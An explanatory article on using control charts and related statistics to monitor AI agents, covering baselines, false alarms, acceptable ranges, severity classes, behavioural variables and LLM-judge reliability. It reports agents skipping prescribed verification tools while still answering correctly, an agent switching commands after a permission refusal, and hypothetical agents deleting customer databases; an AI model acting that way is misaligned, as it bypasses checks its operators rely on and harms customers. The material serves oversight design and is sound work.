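# Designing monitors that flag meaningful deviations in AI agent behaviour

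## How a control chart works, and what it sees of an AI agent

A control chart plots one measurement of a process over time, with limits based on the process's past. Points inside the limits are treated as ordinary variation, while a point outside them is a signal to look for a cause. Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, introduced the method in 1924, according to SAS's software manual *The SHEWHART Procedure*. He developed it for telephone parts, and other industries and hospitals have since adopted it.

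An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools to search files, run commands, edit code and send messages, and by reading the results. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, including all its steps. A monitor is any procedure, such as a fixed rule, a statistic or a second model, that uses the agent's behaviour to determine whether to raise an alarm. When an agent produces hundreds of trajectories a day, many differences between them could trigger an alarm, but most are harmless. Control charts come with a theory of which variation to ignore. However, the theory applies only to the quantity being plotted, and the quantities that are easy to plot for agents are often not the ones people care about.

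### What the logs hold, and what comes later

For example, an agent that fixes software tickets receives a bug report, reads the code, edits it, tests it and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that the project can merge or refuse. Its log is a sequence of tool calls, each paired with a response. *AgentLens* (2026), a method for grading such trajectories, turns every step into a record of the tool, the file, the lines affected, the position in the trajectory and the stage of work. The stage has to be inferred, because reading a test file is exploration before the first edit but may be verification after it.

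Other fields take almost no extra work to collect. OpenTelemetry is a shared standard for recording what software does. Under its conventions, every model call and tool call becomes a timed step, and token use (the amount of text processed) and duration become metrics, as *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes. These numbers arrive within seconds and are easy to graph, but they are ambiguous. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) points out that a request that uses 10,000 tokens might be a successful rewrite, a failed loop of retries or an attempt that a policy blocked. Status codes are ambiguous too. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that a web service's "success" code is no evidence of a correct answer, and that a stale memory record at step 3 may cause a failure that appears only at step 18.

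Logs omit some information. The GitHub job logs that *GH-AWTrace* (2026) examines can include the path and size of the prompt file but not the full prompt text. One agent in that dataset was refused permission, switched to another command and reported that it had published its summary. A reader can learn from the log that the agent finished, but not whether the summary was correct.

For a software fix, the answer to that question can take weeks. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days each. Of these, 203 (4.5%) received a verified fix, meaning a later pull request that repaired the specific change the agent had made. Half of those fixes came in the first week. The signals visible at merge time had nearly identical distributions for merges that later received a fix and merges that didn't. Within a single repository,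 however, a merge with ten times the commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. The 4.5% figure is presumably a lower bound on the error rate, since it omits errors that nobody noticed or that took more than a month to repair. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), which analysed 1,210 merged agent bug fixes, likewise concludes that a successful merge does not reliably reflect code quality.

### Common causes and assignable causes

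Shewhart's starting point was that no process repeats itself exactly. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931), he invites the reader to write the letter *a* again and again, making every one alike. Nobody can, because the paper is uneven, the pencil lead varies, and there are countless other unnamed influences. Yet one person's letters stay within a certain range and remain recognisably that person's. Shewhart therefore defined a phenomenon as controlled when past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future.

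Common-cause variation is the variation a process shows when nothing about it has changed. (Shewhart's term was "chance causes".) An assignable cause is a specific, findable reason why the process has begun to behave differently, such as a worn cutting tool in a factory, or an expired password or new model version for an agent.

Agents have a lot of common-cause variation. *Agent ATO* (2026) compares ten executions on the same issue in Immich, an open-source photo application. Most reached the relevant files, but their repair strategies differed. Of two attempts that pursued a similar repair, one alternated edits with tests and the other never tested its edits. A monitor that flagged every such difference would constantly raise alarms about an unchanged agent. Calling a difference "common cause" means that it doesn't indicate a change in the agent, not that the behaviour is harmless. Failing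 to test edits may be a bad habit that the agent has always had.

Shewhart treated the idea that people can find and remove assignable causes as an empirical claim, and he offered evidence for it. Across about thirty kinds of telephone equipment, the share in control rose from 68% in 1923–24 to 84% by the latter part of 1926 as engineers traced the signals to causes, while the average proportion defective fell from 1.4% to 0.8%. He conceded that this evidence was one-sided because it showed nothing about points inside the limits, so he added a test of an insulating material. Several averages from 204 measurements fell outside the limits, and researchers found and removed the causes. In a second series, every point fell inside the limits, and considerable further work found no more causes.

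### A chart by hand

Suppose the ticket agent handles 200 tickets a day, and a trajectory counts as failed if the project's tests do not pass at the end. The numbers here are invented.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tickets | 18 | 22 | 17 | 21 | 19 | 24 | 16 | 40 | 23 | 20 |
| Failure rate | 9% | 11% | 8.5% | 10.5% | 9.5% | 12% | 8% | 20% | 11.5% | 10% |

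The centre line is the overall failure rate, which is 11% (220 failures in 2,000 tickets). The standard error is the typical distance between a day's rate and the centre line when only chance is at work. For a proportion *p* in groups of *n*, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.11 × 0.89 / 200) = 0.0221, or 2.21 percentage points. The control limits lie three standard errors either side of the centre line ("three-sigma limits"), at 11 − 6.64 = 4.4% and 11 + 6.64 = 17.6%. Day 8's rate of 20% is above the upper limit. Statisticians call this chart a p-chart.

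Suppose the team looks into day 8 and finds that the test server had run out of disk space. It repairs the server, sets that day aside and recalculates. The centre line drops to 10%, the standard error to 2.12 points, and the limits move to 3.6% and 16.4%. Anything from 8 to 32 failed tickets in a day is now ordinary, and 33 or more is a signal. The one-third fall in failures between day 6 and day 7 also counts as ordinary variation, so the chart gives no support for crediting it to whatever the team changed that morning, as a manager watching a dashboard might well have done.

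The formula assumes that every ticket has the same chance of failing and that one failure does not make the next more likely. Real tickets do not meet these assumptions, so a day with many hard tickets can breach the limits even though the agent has not changed.

Shewhart set the limits at three standard errors because, he wrote, experience indicated that three was acceptable; no theorem requires that number. With narrower limits, people search for trouble that does not exist, and with wider ones they miss real trouble. Shewhart wanted an economic balance between the two risks. Whatever the shape of the data, a general inequality guarantees that at most one point in nine from a stable process falls outside three-standard-error limits. For a normal distribution, about 2.7 points in a thousand do.

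Counts of rare events do not follow a normal distribution. NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives an example with a count that averages 0.8 per period. The upper limit is 3.48, and chance alone pushes the count above it 9 times in a thousand, compared with about 1 in a thousand for the upper limit of a normal distribution. The lower limit is zero, and a count cannot fall below zero, so the chart cannot signal an improvement. If an agent's gravest errors averaged 0.8 a day, three in one day would not trigger an alarm.

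### Stable and unacceptable

Shewhart's worked example has two products, each with a year of monthly inspections. For the first, the average proportion defective was 1.09% and the upper limit was about 2.5%. Two months exceeded that limit, May with 15 defective items in 498 and October with 13 in 465. The second product's worst month was February, with 3 defective items in 99. That is 3.0%, the same rate as the first product's May, but February stayed within the limits because they were set wider to allow for the greater random variation in small samples.

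So the second product was in control even though about 1% of it was defective. An item is defective when it fails the engineering specification. The specification limits are based on what users need, whereas control limits are calculated only from the process's past behaviour.

The ticket agent is another example. Its failure rate is steady at 10%. If the people who depend on it can tolerate only 2%, the agent is in control but unacceptable, and its control chart will raise only occasional false alarms. Asking why day 9 had 23 failures and day 10 had 20 would not help, because the difference is routine variation. The team has to change the agent, for example by using a better model, giving it different instructions or requiring a test before every pull request. A fixed threshold at 2% would have revealed the problem on the first morning, but it would also have gone off every morning after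 that, so it could not have marked day 8 as different.

### From choosing data to maintaining the chart

Arithmetic is a small part of the work of setting up and using a control chart. In *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023) divide the work into four phases and argue that researchers have given too little attention to the early ones. They quote Harold Dodge, a colleague of Shewhart's, who described statistical quality control as "90% engineering and 10% statistics".

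In Phase 0 the team chooses the data. For the ticket agent it must decide whether "failed" means failing tests, a refused pull request or a fix within 30 days, and each choice gives a different chart. It must check that the measurement is sound, especially if another language model does the scoring. It must also discard records that do not belong to the process. Zwetsloot and her co-authors give the example of monitoring machine vibration, where readings from maintenance periods must be removed. For agents, a likely counterpart is tickets that a developer cancelled halfway.

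Phase I is the study of past data to establish a baseline, which defines what is normal for the monitor. The ten-day table is a small example. An unusual value should be removed only when someone has found its cause, as with the full disk, because removing valid data biases the limits. Ten days is also very little data. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that a chart needs impractically large samples to perform as well as it would in theory if the process's true average and spread were known.

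Phase II is the monitoring itself. The limits stay fixed, the chart gains a new point each day, and a plan written in advance sets out what happens after a signal. A factory operator can sometimes stop the line, but often can only watch more closely. A team whose customers depend on an agent may also be limited to watching more closely.

Processes change, so the team maintains the chart in Phase III. They regularly compare recent data that raised no signal with the old baseline, and treat a rise in false alarms as a hint that the baseline is out of date. In one system for monitoring escalators, false alarms led the operators to return to Phase 0 and revise how they selected the data. Someone also has to judge which changes to correct and which to accept by setting new limits, and for an agent they have to do this again with every model update.

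### False alarms, misses, recall and precision

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing is wrong, and a miss is a real problem that raises no alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, recall is the share of real problems that raise one, and precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real problems. On a control chart, the position of the limits determines the false-alarm rate and therefore the average run length, which is the average number of points plotted until a signal (*Statistical process control via p-values*, 2026).

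Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 trajectories, of which 20 contain a consequential error, meaning one harmful enough that someone would act if they knew about it. The monitor flags 50 trajectories and is right about 15. Its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its false-alarm rate is 35 out of 980 normal trajectories, or about 3.6%. Its precision is only 15 out of 50, or 30%, because normal trajectories outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. The unit of the false-alarm rate also matters, because 3.6% per trajectory is quite different from 3.6% per step when a trajectory has fifty steps, or per plotted point when there is one point a day.

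The study of follow-up fixes contains two real cases. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues first used a mechanical filter to pick out merges that were followed within 30 days by a "fix" pull request touching at least one of the same files. The filter picked out 1,032 of the 4,505 merges, and closer checking left 203, so if the checking was right, the filter's precision was about 20%. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's work, did most of the checking. A human relabelled a sample and confirmed 27 of the 30 pairs that the judge had called direct fixes, a precision of 90%. Neither number measures recall. A repair that touched different files, or arrived after 30 days, never became a candidate, and counting such repairs would have required searching cases that had not been flagged.

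### Two meanings of "deviation"

People who ask a monitor to flag deviations may mean a single unusual trajectory, such as one in which the agent deletes a customer's database while fixing a typo. Or they may mean a change in how often something happens across many trajectories.

The p-chart above is nearly useless for detecting the deleted database. If that trajectory counts as failed, the day's total goes from 20 to 21, well inside the limits, and if the tests happened to pass, the total does not change. A gradual rise in the failure rate from 10% to 12% shows up in the daily totals but not in individual failures. It adds four ordinary failures a day, and a reviewer who read them one at a time would find nothing odd. The chart is still slow to detect the rise, since at a true rate of 12% the daily count reaches 33 on only about 4% of days. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend using Shewhart's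 chart for large shifts and isolated outliers, together with a chart with memory, such as the CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until they cross a threshold.

An "isolated outlier" in their sense is a single odd point on the chart, and each point here covers a whole day. To catch the deleted database, a monitor has to examine each trajectory separately, perhaps each tool call, and measure something that makes a deletion stand out. Somebody then restores a backup and withdraws the agent's permissions, within minutes if possible. Investigating the creeping rate instead means comparing this month's tickets, prompts and model version with last month's, because the cause is unlikely to be visible in any single trajectory.

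## When a detectable change is worth an alarm

A change in an agent's error rate is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. It is practically significant when its consequences are large enough that someone would want to act. A point outside three-sigma limits is statistically significant more or less by definition. Whether it is also practically significant depends on how the error affects people, which the formula for the limits does not include.

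The gap between a detectable change and one worth an alarm rarely causes trouble when there is little data, because only big changes exceed the limits, but with a lot of data small ones do too. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) cites the statistician John Tukey, who thought it foolish to ask whether two effects differ, since they are "(almost) always different for some decimal place". Companies meet the same problem when they test product changes. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) points out that a change that raises sales by 0.1% may be real and still not pay for the work of introducing it.

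### Sensitivity follows volume

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 trajectories a day and a monitor counts two kinds of error. Formatting errors, such as a summary with a missing heading, occur in 1.00% of trajectories. Deletions of a customer's data happen once a day on average. (These numbers are invented, like those for the ticket agent.)

The standard error of the formatting rate is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 100,000), or 0.031 percentage points, which puts the upper limit at about 1.09%. If the true rate rises to 1.15%, which adds 150 badly formatted summaries a day, the daily figure will cross that limit on about 95% of days, so the team will almost certainly get an alarm on the first day.

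For rare, independent events, the standard error of a daily count is roughly the square root of its average. Deletions average one a day, so the upper limit, three standard errors above the average, is 1 + 3 = 4, and only a day with five or more exceeds it. If the average doubles to two, about 5% of days will have five or more deletions, so the team will wait about 19 days on average for a signal. By then the agents will have deleted customers' data about 38 times, 19 more than at the old rate.

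The same arithmetic works for any error. If an error normally occurs *c* times a day and its rate rises by a fraction *r*, the daily count goes up by *rc* while its standard error is about √*c*, so the shift is about *r*√*c* standard errors. The shift is 0.15 × √1,000 ≈ 4.7 for the formatting errors and 1 × √1 = 1 for the deletions. To reach the limit on a typical day, a rate has to rise by 3/√*c*, which is 9.5% for an error that happens a thousand times a day and 300% for one that happens once. Because this calculation doesn't include severity, a monitor built from standard control charts will be more sensitive to frequent errors than to rare ones, even when the rare ones are more severe. More traffic doesn't close the gap. With ten times as many trajectories, a 3% rise in formatting errors would be enough to reach the limit, while deletions would still have to nearly double.

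Real data make the formatting chart even more likely to raise alarms over small changes. Kuiper and Goedhart (2023), in *Optimized control charts using indifference regions*, list seasonal effects and differences between operators among the causes of small, real shifts that a short baseline period can miss. With limits only 0.09 points from the centre line, a slightly different mix of requests on Mondays may be enough to trigger an alarm.

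A deletion chart that raises no alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed. One deletion on one day is compatible with a true daily average anywhere from nearly zero to more than five. To show that no important change has occurred, statisticians use an equivalence test. Unlike the usual test, it starts from the assumption that there is an important change, which is rejected only if the data show that any change lies within a range too small to matter.

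### A range of acceptable rates

Most research on control charts takes a single value as normal. Zwetsloot and colleagues observe that nearly every paper on live monitoring assumes that any change, whatever its size, should be detected as quickly as possible. In 2019 Woodall and Faltin proposed replacing the single value with three regions. In the in-control region, the process may have moved, but by too little to matter. In the out-of-control region, it has moved far enough that the team wants to know quickly. The indifference region lies between them. Changes there are too large to count as in control but too small to be worth an alarm, so it doesn't much matter whether the chart signals.

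Kuiper and Goedhart turn this into a calculation. Measure shifts in standard errors, and call the largest acceptable shift δ₀ and the smallest shift that needs quick detection δ₁. For a Shewhart chart the only thing to set is *L*, the distance of the limits from the centre line, which is normally 3. Choose the average run length (ARL) that is tolerable when the process sits at the very edge of the acceptable range, and solve

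1/ARL = 1 − Φ(*L* − δ₀) + Φ(−*L* − δ₀),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. The right-hand side is the chance that a point falls above the upper limit or below the lower one when the process has shifted by δ₀. With δ₀ = 0 and *L* = 3 it gives the familiar 0.27%. With δ₀ = 1 and an ARL of 500, *L* comes to 3.878. Once δ₀ is fairly large, points almost never fall beyond the far limit, so the rule becomes simple: start from the edge of the acceptable range and add about three standard errors.

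For the formatting errors, the team might decide that anything up to 1.2% is tolerable and that 1.5% needs attention. At 1.2% the standard error is 0.034 percentage points, so a limit three standard errors higher is 1.30%. A rate of 1.15% now produces practically no signals, while a rate of 1.5% crosses the limit practically every day. The volume is high enough that the team can remove the trivial alarm and still detect the changes it cares about.

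Smaller samples make the trade more painful. On an ordinary Shewhart chart a shift of three standard errors takes two points to detect on average; with *L* = 3.878 it takes about five. In Kuiper and Goedhart's data on silicon wafers, the ordinary chart signalled a lasting shift at observation 43 and the widened chart at observation 45. They also simulated a process with two temporary shifts of one standard deviation and, from observation 161, a lasting shift of three. The widened Shewhart chart still gave one signal during a temporary shift. Charts with memory, tuned for the same acceptable range, ignored both temporary shifts and caught the lasting one immediately. (In a CUSUM, the number to adjust is its reference value, the amount subtracted from each deviation before adding it up.)

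None of this helps with the deletions, because an indifference region can only make a chart less sensitive, and the deletion chart was already too slow.

### Acceptance control charts

The idea goes back to R. A. Freund's 1957 article "Acceptance Control Charts", and the method is now an international standard, ISO's *Control charts* (2020). It assumes that some assignable causes are real and known but not worth removing. For example, when a factory stamps parts from batches of metal, each batch has a slightly different hardness, so the process moves to a new level whenever the batch changes. A standard chart would signal repeatedly, and each investigation would find the same cause, the metal's hardness.

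The standard therefore defines an acceptable process level (APL), which the chart should almost always accept, and a rejectable process level (RPL), which it should almost never accept. The user chooses α, the risk of rejecting a process at the APL, and β, the risk of accepting one at the RPL. Both are often 5%. If σ is the spread of individual measurements and *n* the number in each sample, the upper limit is

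APL + *z*(α) × σ/√*n*,

where *z*(α) is the number of standard errors that a normal variable exceeds with probability α, or 1.645 for 5%. An earlier version, ISO's *Acceptance control Charts* (1993), also gives the sample size that keeps both risks to their chosen values:

*n* = [(*z*(α) + *z*(β)) × σ / (RPL − APL)]².

Suppose the ticket agent's users accept a failure rate of 10% and want action at 14%. With both risks at 5%, and allowing for the slightly larger spread at 14%, each plotted point needs about 700 tickets, or three and a half days of work. If they want action at 12% instead, each point needs about 2,600 tickets, or thirteen days, because halving the indifference region roughly quadruples the data required.

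Holmes and Mergen's *Building an Acceptance Chart* gives an example with very wide limits. The specification is 50 ± 10, individual items have a standard deviation of 1, and each sample contains nine items. The worst quality they accept is about 2.5% of items above 60, which corresponds to a process average of 58. Adding two standard errors to that average gives an upper limit of 58.67, compared with 51 on an ordinary three-sigma chart centred on 50. Holmes and Mergen would drop the word "control" from the chart's name, because meeting a specification and staying stable are independent. ISO is more cautious. It restricts the method to processes whose ordinary variation is small compared with what users tolerate, and it requires a separate check that the variation within samples remains stable.

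The 1993 standard describes one more use, which is to take an existing chart and calculate backwards to the levels it effectively accepts and rejects. Applied to the two charts above, with both risks at 5%, it gives this:

| | Formatting errors | Data deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Usual number per day | 1,000 | 1 |
| Upper control limit | 1,094 | 4 |
| Effective APL (signal on 5% of days) | 1,042 | about 2 |
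| Effective RPL (signal on 95% of days) | 1,150 | about 9 |

By using three-sigma limits without thinking about it, the company has adopted a policy that nobody there would approve, under which two deleted customer datasets a day are acceptable and only nine a day are sure to attract attention.

### Does every signal deserve an investigation?

Many practitioners would resist widening any limits. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

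1. Chance alone rarely puts a point outside the limits, so a signal usually means that something has changed.
2. Whatever changed is specific, and someone who looks for it can find it.
3. A small change today may be the early symptom of a larger problem.
4. Looking into it now costs less than dealing with the larger problem later.
5. So every signal deserves an investigation.

The first premise is weaker when a company runs many charts. Marc Schaeffers, who works for a vendor of process-control software, describes a semiconductor manufacturer with 60,000 charts, almost all in control, in an article for *Beyond the Statistics* (Schaeffers, 2026). If each new point has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm, every round of points produces about 160 signals from processes that have not changed. Donald Wheeler, a statistician who has long defended three-sigma limits, replied under the article that false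 alarms matter only while a process is predictable, because in an unpredictable one the real signals far outnumber them. He is right about a single unpredictable process, but his point doesn't help an engineer monitoring 60,000 processes that are mostly in control.

The formatting alarm is different because the rate really did rise, so the argument depends on its later premises. The second premise is often true, although finding a cause doesn't always mean being able to remove it, as the batches of metal show.

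The case for investigating is strongest on the third premise. A post in the user community of JMP, a maker of statistical software, argues that people often ignore small periodic shifts as noise when they could be learning from them. Such shifts can reveal accidental experiments, in which an input has changed but has not yet caused a problem. This applies fairly well to agents. A new model version or a reworded system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before each task) may affect many behaviours at once, and the change will show first in the frequent ones. The formatting chart could register it within a day, while the deletion chart would take nearly three weeks. Trivial errors can therefore be useful to monitor, provided that they share causes with serious ones. A team would have to find out from its own incidents whether formatting errors and deletions share any.

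The fourth premise fails most often, because investigators' time is limited. If they spend an afternoon on missing headings, nobody reads the trajectories that touched customer data. Investigation also tends to end in intervention, and ISO warns of "tampering", which is adjusting a process that was fine. An engineer who edits the system prompt after every formatting alarm changes the agent each time, in ways nobody has measured.

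The argument does support a weaker conclusion, that every signal should be recorded and receive at least a simple response. Software can compare the time of a signal with the dates of model updates and prompt edits with very little effort, and it need not interrupt anyone unless the shift reaches the out-of-control region or coincides with a change to the agent. Schaeffers recommends something similar for factories, where the chart keeps every point and violation but the operator hears only about those that carry a real risk of bad product.

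### Who decides what matters

No formula supplies δ₀ or the APL. Zwetsloot and colleagues say that practitioners have to specify which changes matter, and practitioners disagree. *The Least Difference in Means* (2022) describes two hypothetical scientists who set different thresholds for a meaningful effect, perhaps because their fields have different needs. They can still agree on the results that clear both thresholds. Similarly, an agent's developers may regard a missing heading in its summaries as cosmetic, while the same error stops the invoices of a customer whose software reads those summaries automatically. If the developers and the customer can't agree on one threshold, they can set alarms for changes that both consider important and review the rest on a schedule.

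The car industry now faces this at scale. On 1 July 2026 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American trade body, and its German counterpart VDA published a joint manual on process control, announced in AIAG's *International Cooperation for Higher Quality* (2026). According to Schaeffers, the manual lets companies choose how wide their control limits are but gives little guidance on how to choose. He asks who would make and document that decision for each of 5,000 charts, and expects many manufacturers to use one common default and make exceptions only for a clear engineering or customer requirement. He recommends three-sigma limits as the default.

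Schaeffers prefers to leave the alarm limits alone and rank the alarms by Ppk, which is the distance from the process average to the nearest specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. At a Ppk of 12 a signal poses almost no risk to the product, while the same signal at 1.33 needs immediate attention. Schaeffers's company sells software that does this, but the reasoning is sound wherever a specification exists. Many agent behaviours have no specification. A team can't calculate how far its agent is from an unacceptable rate of misleading summaries until somebody has defined that rate.

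The statistical literature mostly omits incentives. The people who choose the acceptable range are often the ones who would have to answer the alarms, which gives them a reason to prefer a wider range that produces fewer alarms. People harmed by an undetected error, such as a customer whose data was deleted, are rarely consulted. Under the 2020 standard, it is essential to define the acceptable level before calculating the sample size and the limit. An agent team would therefore record the tolerable rate of each error, the reason for it and the name of the person responsible before anyone has seen how many alarms that rate would produce.

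### Severity weights and severity classes

A chart can reflect importance by giving more serious errors more points, which quality engineers call "demerits". In Quality Digest's *Weighted Pareto Control Charts Work*, an inspector multiplies each defect by a weight for its severity and plots demerits per unit, so that a few critical defects outrank a larger number of minor ones. Three samples of 300, 500 and 700 units scored 0.98, 0.27 and 0.29 demerits per unit.

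Suppose the company gives a formatting error 1 point and a deletion 100, to reflect their relative importance. An ordinary day then scores 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error is √(1² × 1,000 + 100² × 1), or about 105. The extra 150 formatting errors now move the total by 1.4 standard errors, compared with almost five on their own chart, so they are much less likely to trigger a trivial alarm. But a doubling of deletions adds only 100 points, slightly less than one standard error, which is no better than on the deletion chart alone. A larger weight won't fix this, because it adds no data about deletions. It multiplies their random variation along with the signal, so the shift can approach one standard error but never exceed it.

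The weights are also hard to defend. A severity scale only puts errors in order, so it can't justify counting a deletion as a hundred times worse than a missing heading. Chimka and Qilu (2013), in *Assessment of Traditional Demerits and a New Ordinal Alternative*, call the method theoretically flawed for this reason, but the alternative they tested, which used only the order of severity, was no more powerful. A more practical problem is that errors can cancel out in a single total. If a day has one more deletion than usual but 100 fewer formatting errors, the score is unchanged.

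A team can sort errors into classes, such as cosmetic, costly and grave, and give each class its own chart, acceptable range and response. A fall in one class then can't cancel out a rise in another. People can also usually agree on an error's class more easily than on whether its weight should be 80 or 120. Several companies already sort agent incidents by severity in this way.

### Errors that should alarm every time

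Some errors are grave enough that one occurrence should raise an alarm, whatever the usual rate. Deleting a customer's database probably qualifies, and so would sending medical records to a stranger. Control charts can stop flagging these errors when they become more frequent. For a daily count that averages *m*, the upper limit is *m* + 3√*m*. If an agent deletes a database once a month, the limit is 0.58, so every deletion raises an alarm. If it does so once a week, the limit is 1.28, so a single deletion in a day does not. The limit reaches 1 at about one deletion every eleven days. If an agent starts deleting databases more often than that and its team recalculates the limits from recent data, a single deletion will no longer raise an alarm.

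Even control charts designed for rare failures only detect changes in the failure rate. JMP's *On 100 years of the Shewhart control chart* suggests charts based on the geometric distribution when failures are rare, which in effect track the number of successes between failures. These charts detect a change in a low rate sooner, but losing a database harms the customer even if the rate hasn't changed. An alarm about the agent's usual weekly deletion is false in control-chart terms, because the process hasn't changed, but it is correct by the definition of precision that matters to the people responsible, because the deletion is a real problem.

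The acceptable level of grave errors, such as deletions, is zero, and the right tool for catching them is a fixed rule that checks each trajectory without a baseline. This is practical because grave errors are rare. One deletion a day raises one correct alarm, whereas the same rule for formatting errors would raise a thousand alarms a day. A chart of the deletion rate is still useful for showing over months whether the agent is getting better or worse.

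The difficulty is then recognising the error. Coding agents delete temporary files all the time, and the log entry for a harmless deletion can look much like the entry for a disastrous one. If the rule wrongly flags one trajectory in a thousand, then at 100,000 trajectories a day it will raise about a hundred false alarms for each harmful deletion. For the rule to distinguish the two, someone must have chosen to log details such as whether the path belonged to a customer or whether a backup existed.

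## Choosing which variables to monitor

A monitor can catch only errors that change the variables it measures. For an AI agent, these variables fall into four classes, which differ in how directly they indicate harm. Operational measures, such as latency, tokens and the number of steps, show how much effort a trajectory took. Behavioural variables record what the agent did, including the tools it called, the checks it skipped and the permissions it requested. Judged quality is a score that a reviewer, usually an LLM judge, gives the work. Verified outcomes record what happened afterwards, such as whether a software fix kept working or a customer had to write in again.

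| Variable | Cost | Delay | Errors it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational counts | Almost nothing, since the logs already hold them | Seconds | Wrong answers that take a normal amount of effort |
| Behaviour | A list of expected or forbidden actions for each kind of task | Seconds to minutes | Right actions with wrong inputs; faults in the procedure itself |
| Judged quality | A model call for each trajectory, plus human checks of the judge | Minutes | Errors that the judge cannot recognise from the log |
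| Verified outcomes | Human review, or a way to link each trajectory to later events | Days to months | Harm that nobody noticed; skipped checks that have not yet mattered |

The cost of using a judge model depends on how much text it reads. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports costs of about $0.0002 per item for a small judge and $0.0016 for a strong one, with items of roughly 600 tokens. Scoring 100,000 of these short items a day would cost about $20 with the small judge or $156 with the strong one. Agent trajectories can be tens of thousands of tokens long, and judging all of them would cost many times more, so teams have a reason to monitor token counts instead.

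### Correct answers without the checks

Before a company accepts another business as a customer, it has to verify that the business is what it claims to be. An agent can do this by calling a series of verification tools, or it can read the application and guess, and a correct guess gives the same final answer as verification would.

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, measured how often agents skip tools they are expected to call. They ran 15,475 trials with four open-weight models on SOP-Bench, a benchmark of written business procedures with simulated tools. The model either received the whole procedure in its system prompt or got it one step at a time from a server, which waited for the model to report on each step before releasing the next. A trial counted as following the procedure if the model called at least half of the expected tools.

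When models had the whole procedure in the prompt, 31% to 49% of their correct answers about business customers came from trials that did not meet this standard. For Kimi K2.5, the most capable of the four models, it was 34 of 71. Across the twelve domains where the measure was usable, the share was between 2.4% and 6.8%. The measure includes trials in which the model called some of the prescribed tools, although the paper's introduction describes the business-customer answers as produced without any. When the server released the steps one at a time, the share for business customers fell to 3 of 39 for the smallest model and to zero for the other three. This was partly by design, since the server withholds each step until the model reports finishing the previous one.

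A chart of accuracy alone would not have shown the skipped checks. In a preliminary test with one model, DeepSeek V3.2, Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures in stricter language that named the exact tool for each step. Accuracy rose from 61% to 83%, but the share of correct answers that bypassed the procedure also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%.

Operational counts would have been misleading in a different way. For Kimi K2.5, releasing the steps one at a time nearly eliminated the skipped checks, but it also raised the average input from about 30,000 tokens to 63,000 and the average duration from 37 seconds to 81. A chart of tokens or latency would have triggered an alert almost immediately, and an engineer would probably have looked for a fault.

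The behavioural measure compares only the names of tools, so an agent that looked up the wrong company, or ignored what the tool returned, would pass. The result also depends on what share of the expected tools an agent must use. When Schabert and Peters required all of them instead of half, two of the four models followed the procedure less often with step-by-step delivery than with the full prompt.

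Choosing a behavioural variable also means assuming that the procedure is correct. In a warehouse domain that Schabert and Peters left out of their main results, the simulated barcode tool disagreed with the benchmark's answer key in 62 of 150 cases. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 45% when it followed the procedure and 57% when it bypassed the tool and took the answer from its input data. A monitor for skipped checks would therefore have flagged the agent when it was more accurate, and one for accuracy would have rated it higher for ignoring its instructions. Schabert and Peters found the faulty tool by reading the step-by-step records of trials in which the agent followed the procedure and still failed.

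### Testing the judge as an instrument

Tool names can't show whether a summary is misleading. Someone has to read it, and at high volume the reader is usually an LLM judge. Before a factory charts the readings from a gauge, it finds out how much of their variation comes from the gauge itself. Engineers call this measurement-system analysis. In a typical study, several people measure the same parts several times, and the analyst splits up the variance:

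variance of readings = variance between parts + repeatability variance + reproducibility variance.

Repeatability variance is the spread in results when one person repeatedly measures the same part with the same gauge. Reproducibility variance comes from differences between the people measuring. The analysis also covers bias (the average distance from a reference value), stability (whether the bias changes over time) and resolution (the smallest difference the gauge can register). AIAG publishes the car industry's manual on the subject. Research on LLM judges has begun to cite it, for example *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026).

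For an LLM judge, trajectories replace the parts, and different model versions or prompts replace the people. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) expresses a judge's reliability as the share of variance that reflects real differences in quality. A value of 0.7 means the other 30% of the variance is measurement error.

A judge's scores can be repeatable enough for some purposes but not for others. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated its judge's scoring ten times on 200 items per task. The uncertainty in the average scores was small enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as large as the gap between neighbours in the ranking. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) asked a judge to rank ten nearly tied candidates and sent the identical request again the next day. Agreement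 was 0.78, below the 0.99 standard they had set in advance. Repeats on the same day agreed no better, so the delay did not explain the shortfall. A likely cause is that shared servers process many requests together, which can change the calculations slightly and flip a close decision. The near-ties made this a worst case, but a monitor's judge could be similarly unstable on trajectories that are on the border between acceptable and unacceptable.

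Replacing the judge with a newer model can do more damage. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change:

- The whole scale shifts. Qwen 3.6 scored about 0.3 standard deviations more leniently than Qwen 3.5. A team can recalibrate for this.
- The order of the items changes. No adjustment to the old scores can recover the new order, so the team has to score the items again.
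- The judge stops discriminating. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. The team should not use such a judge.

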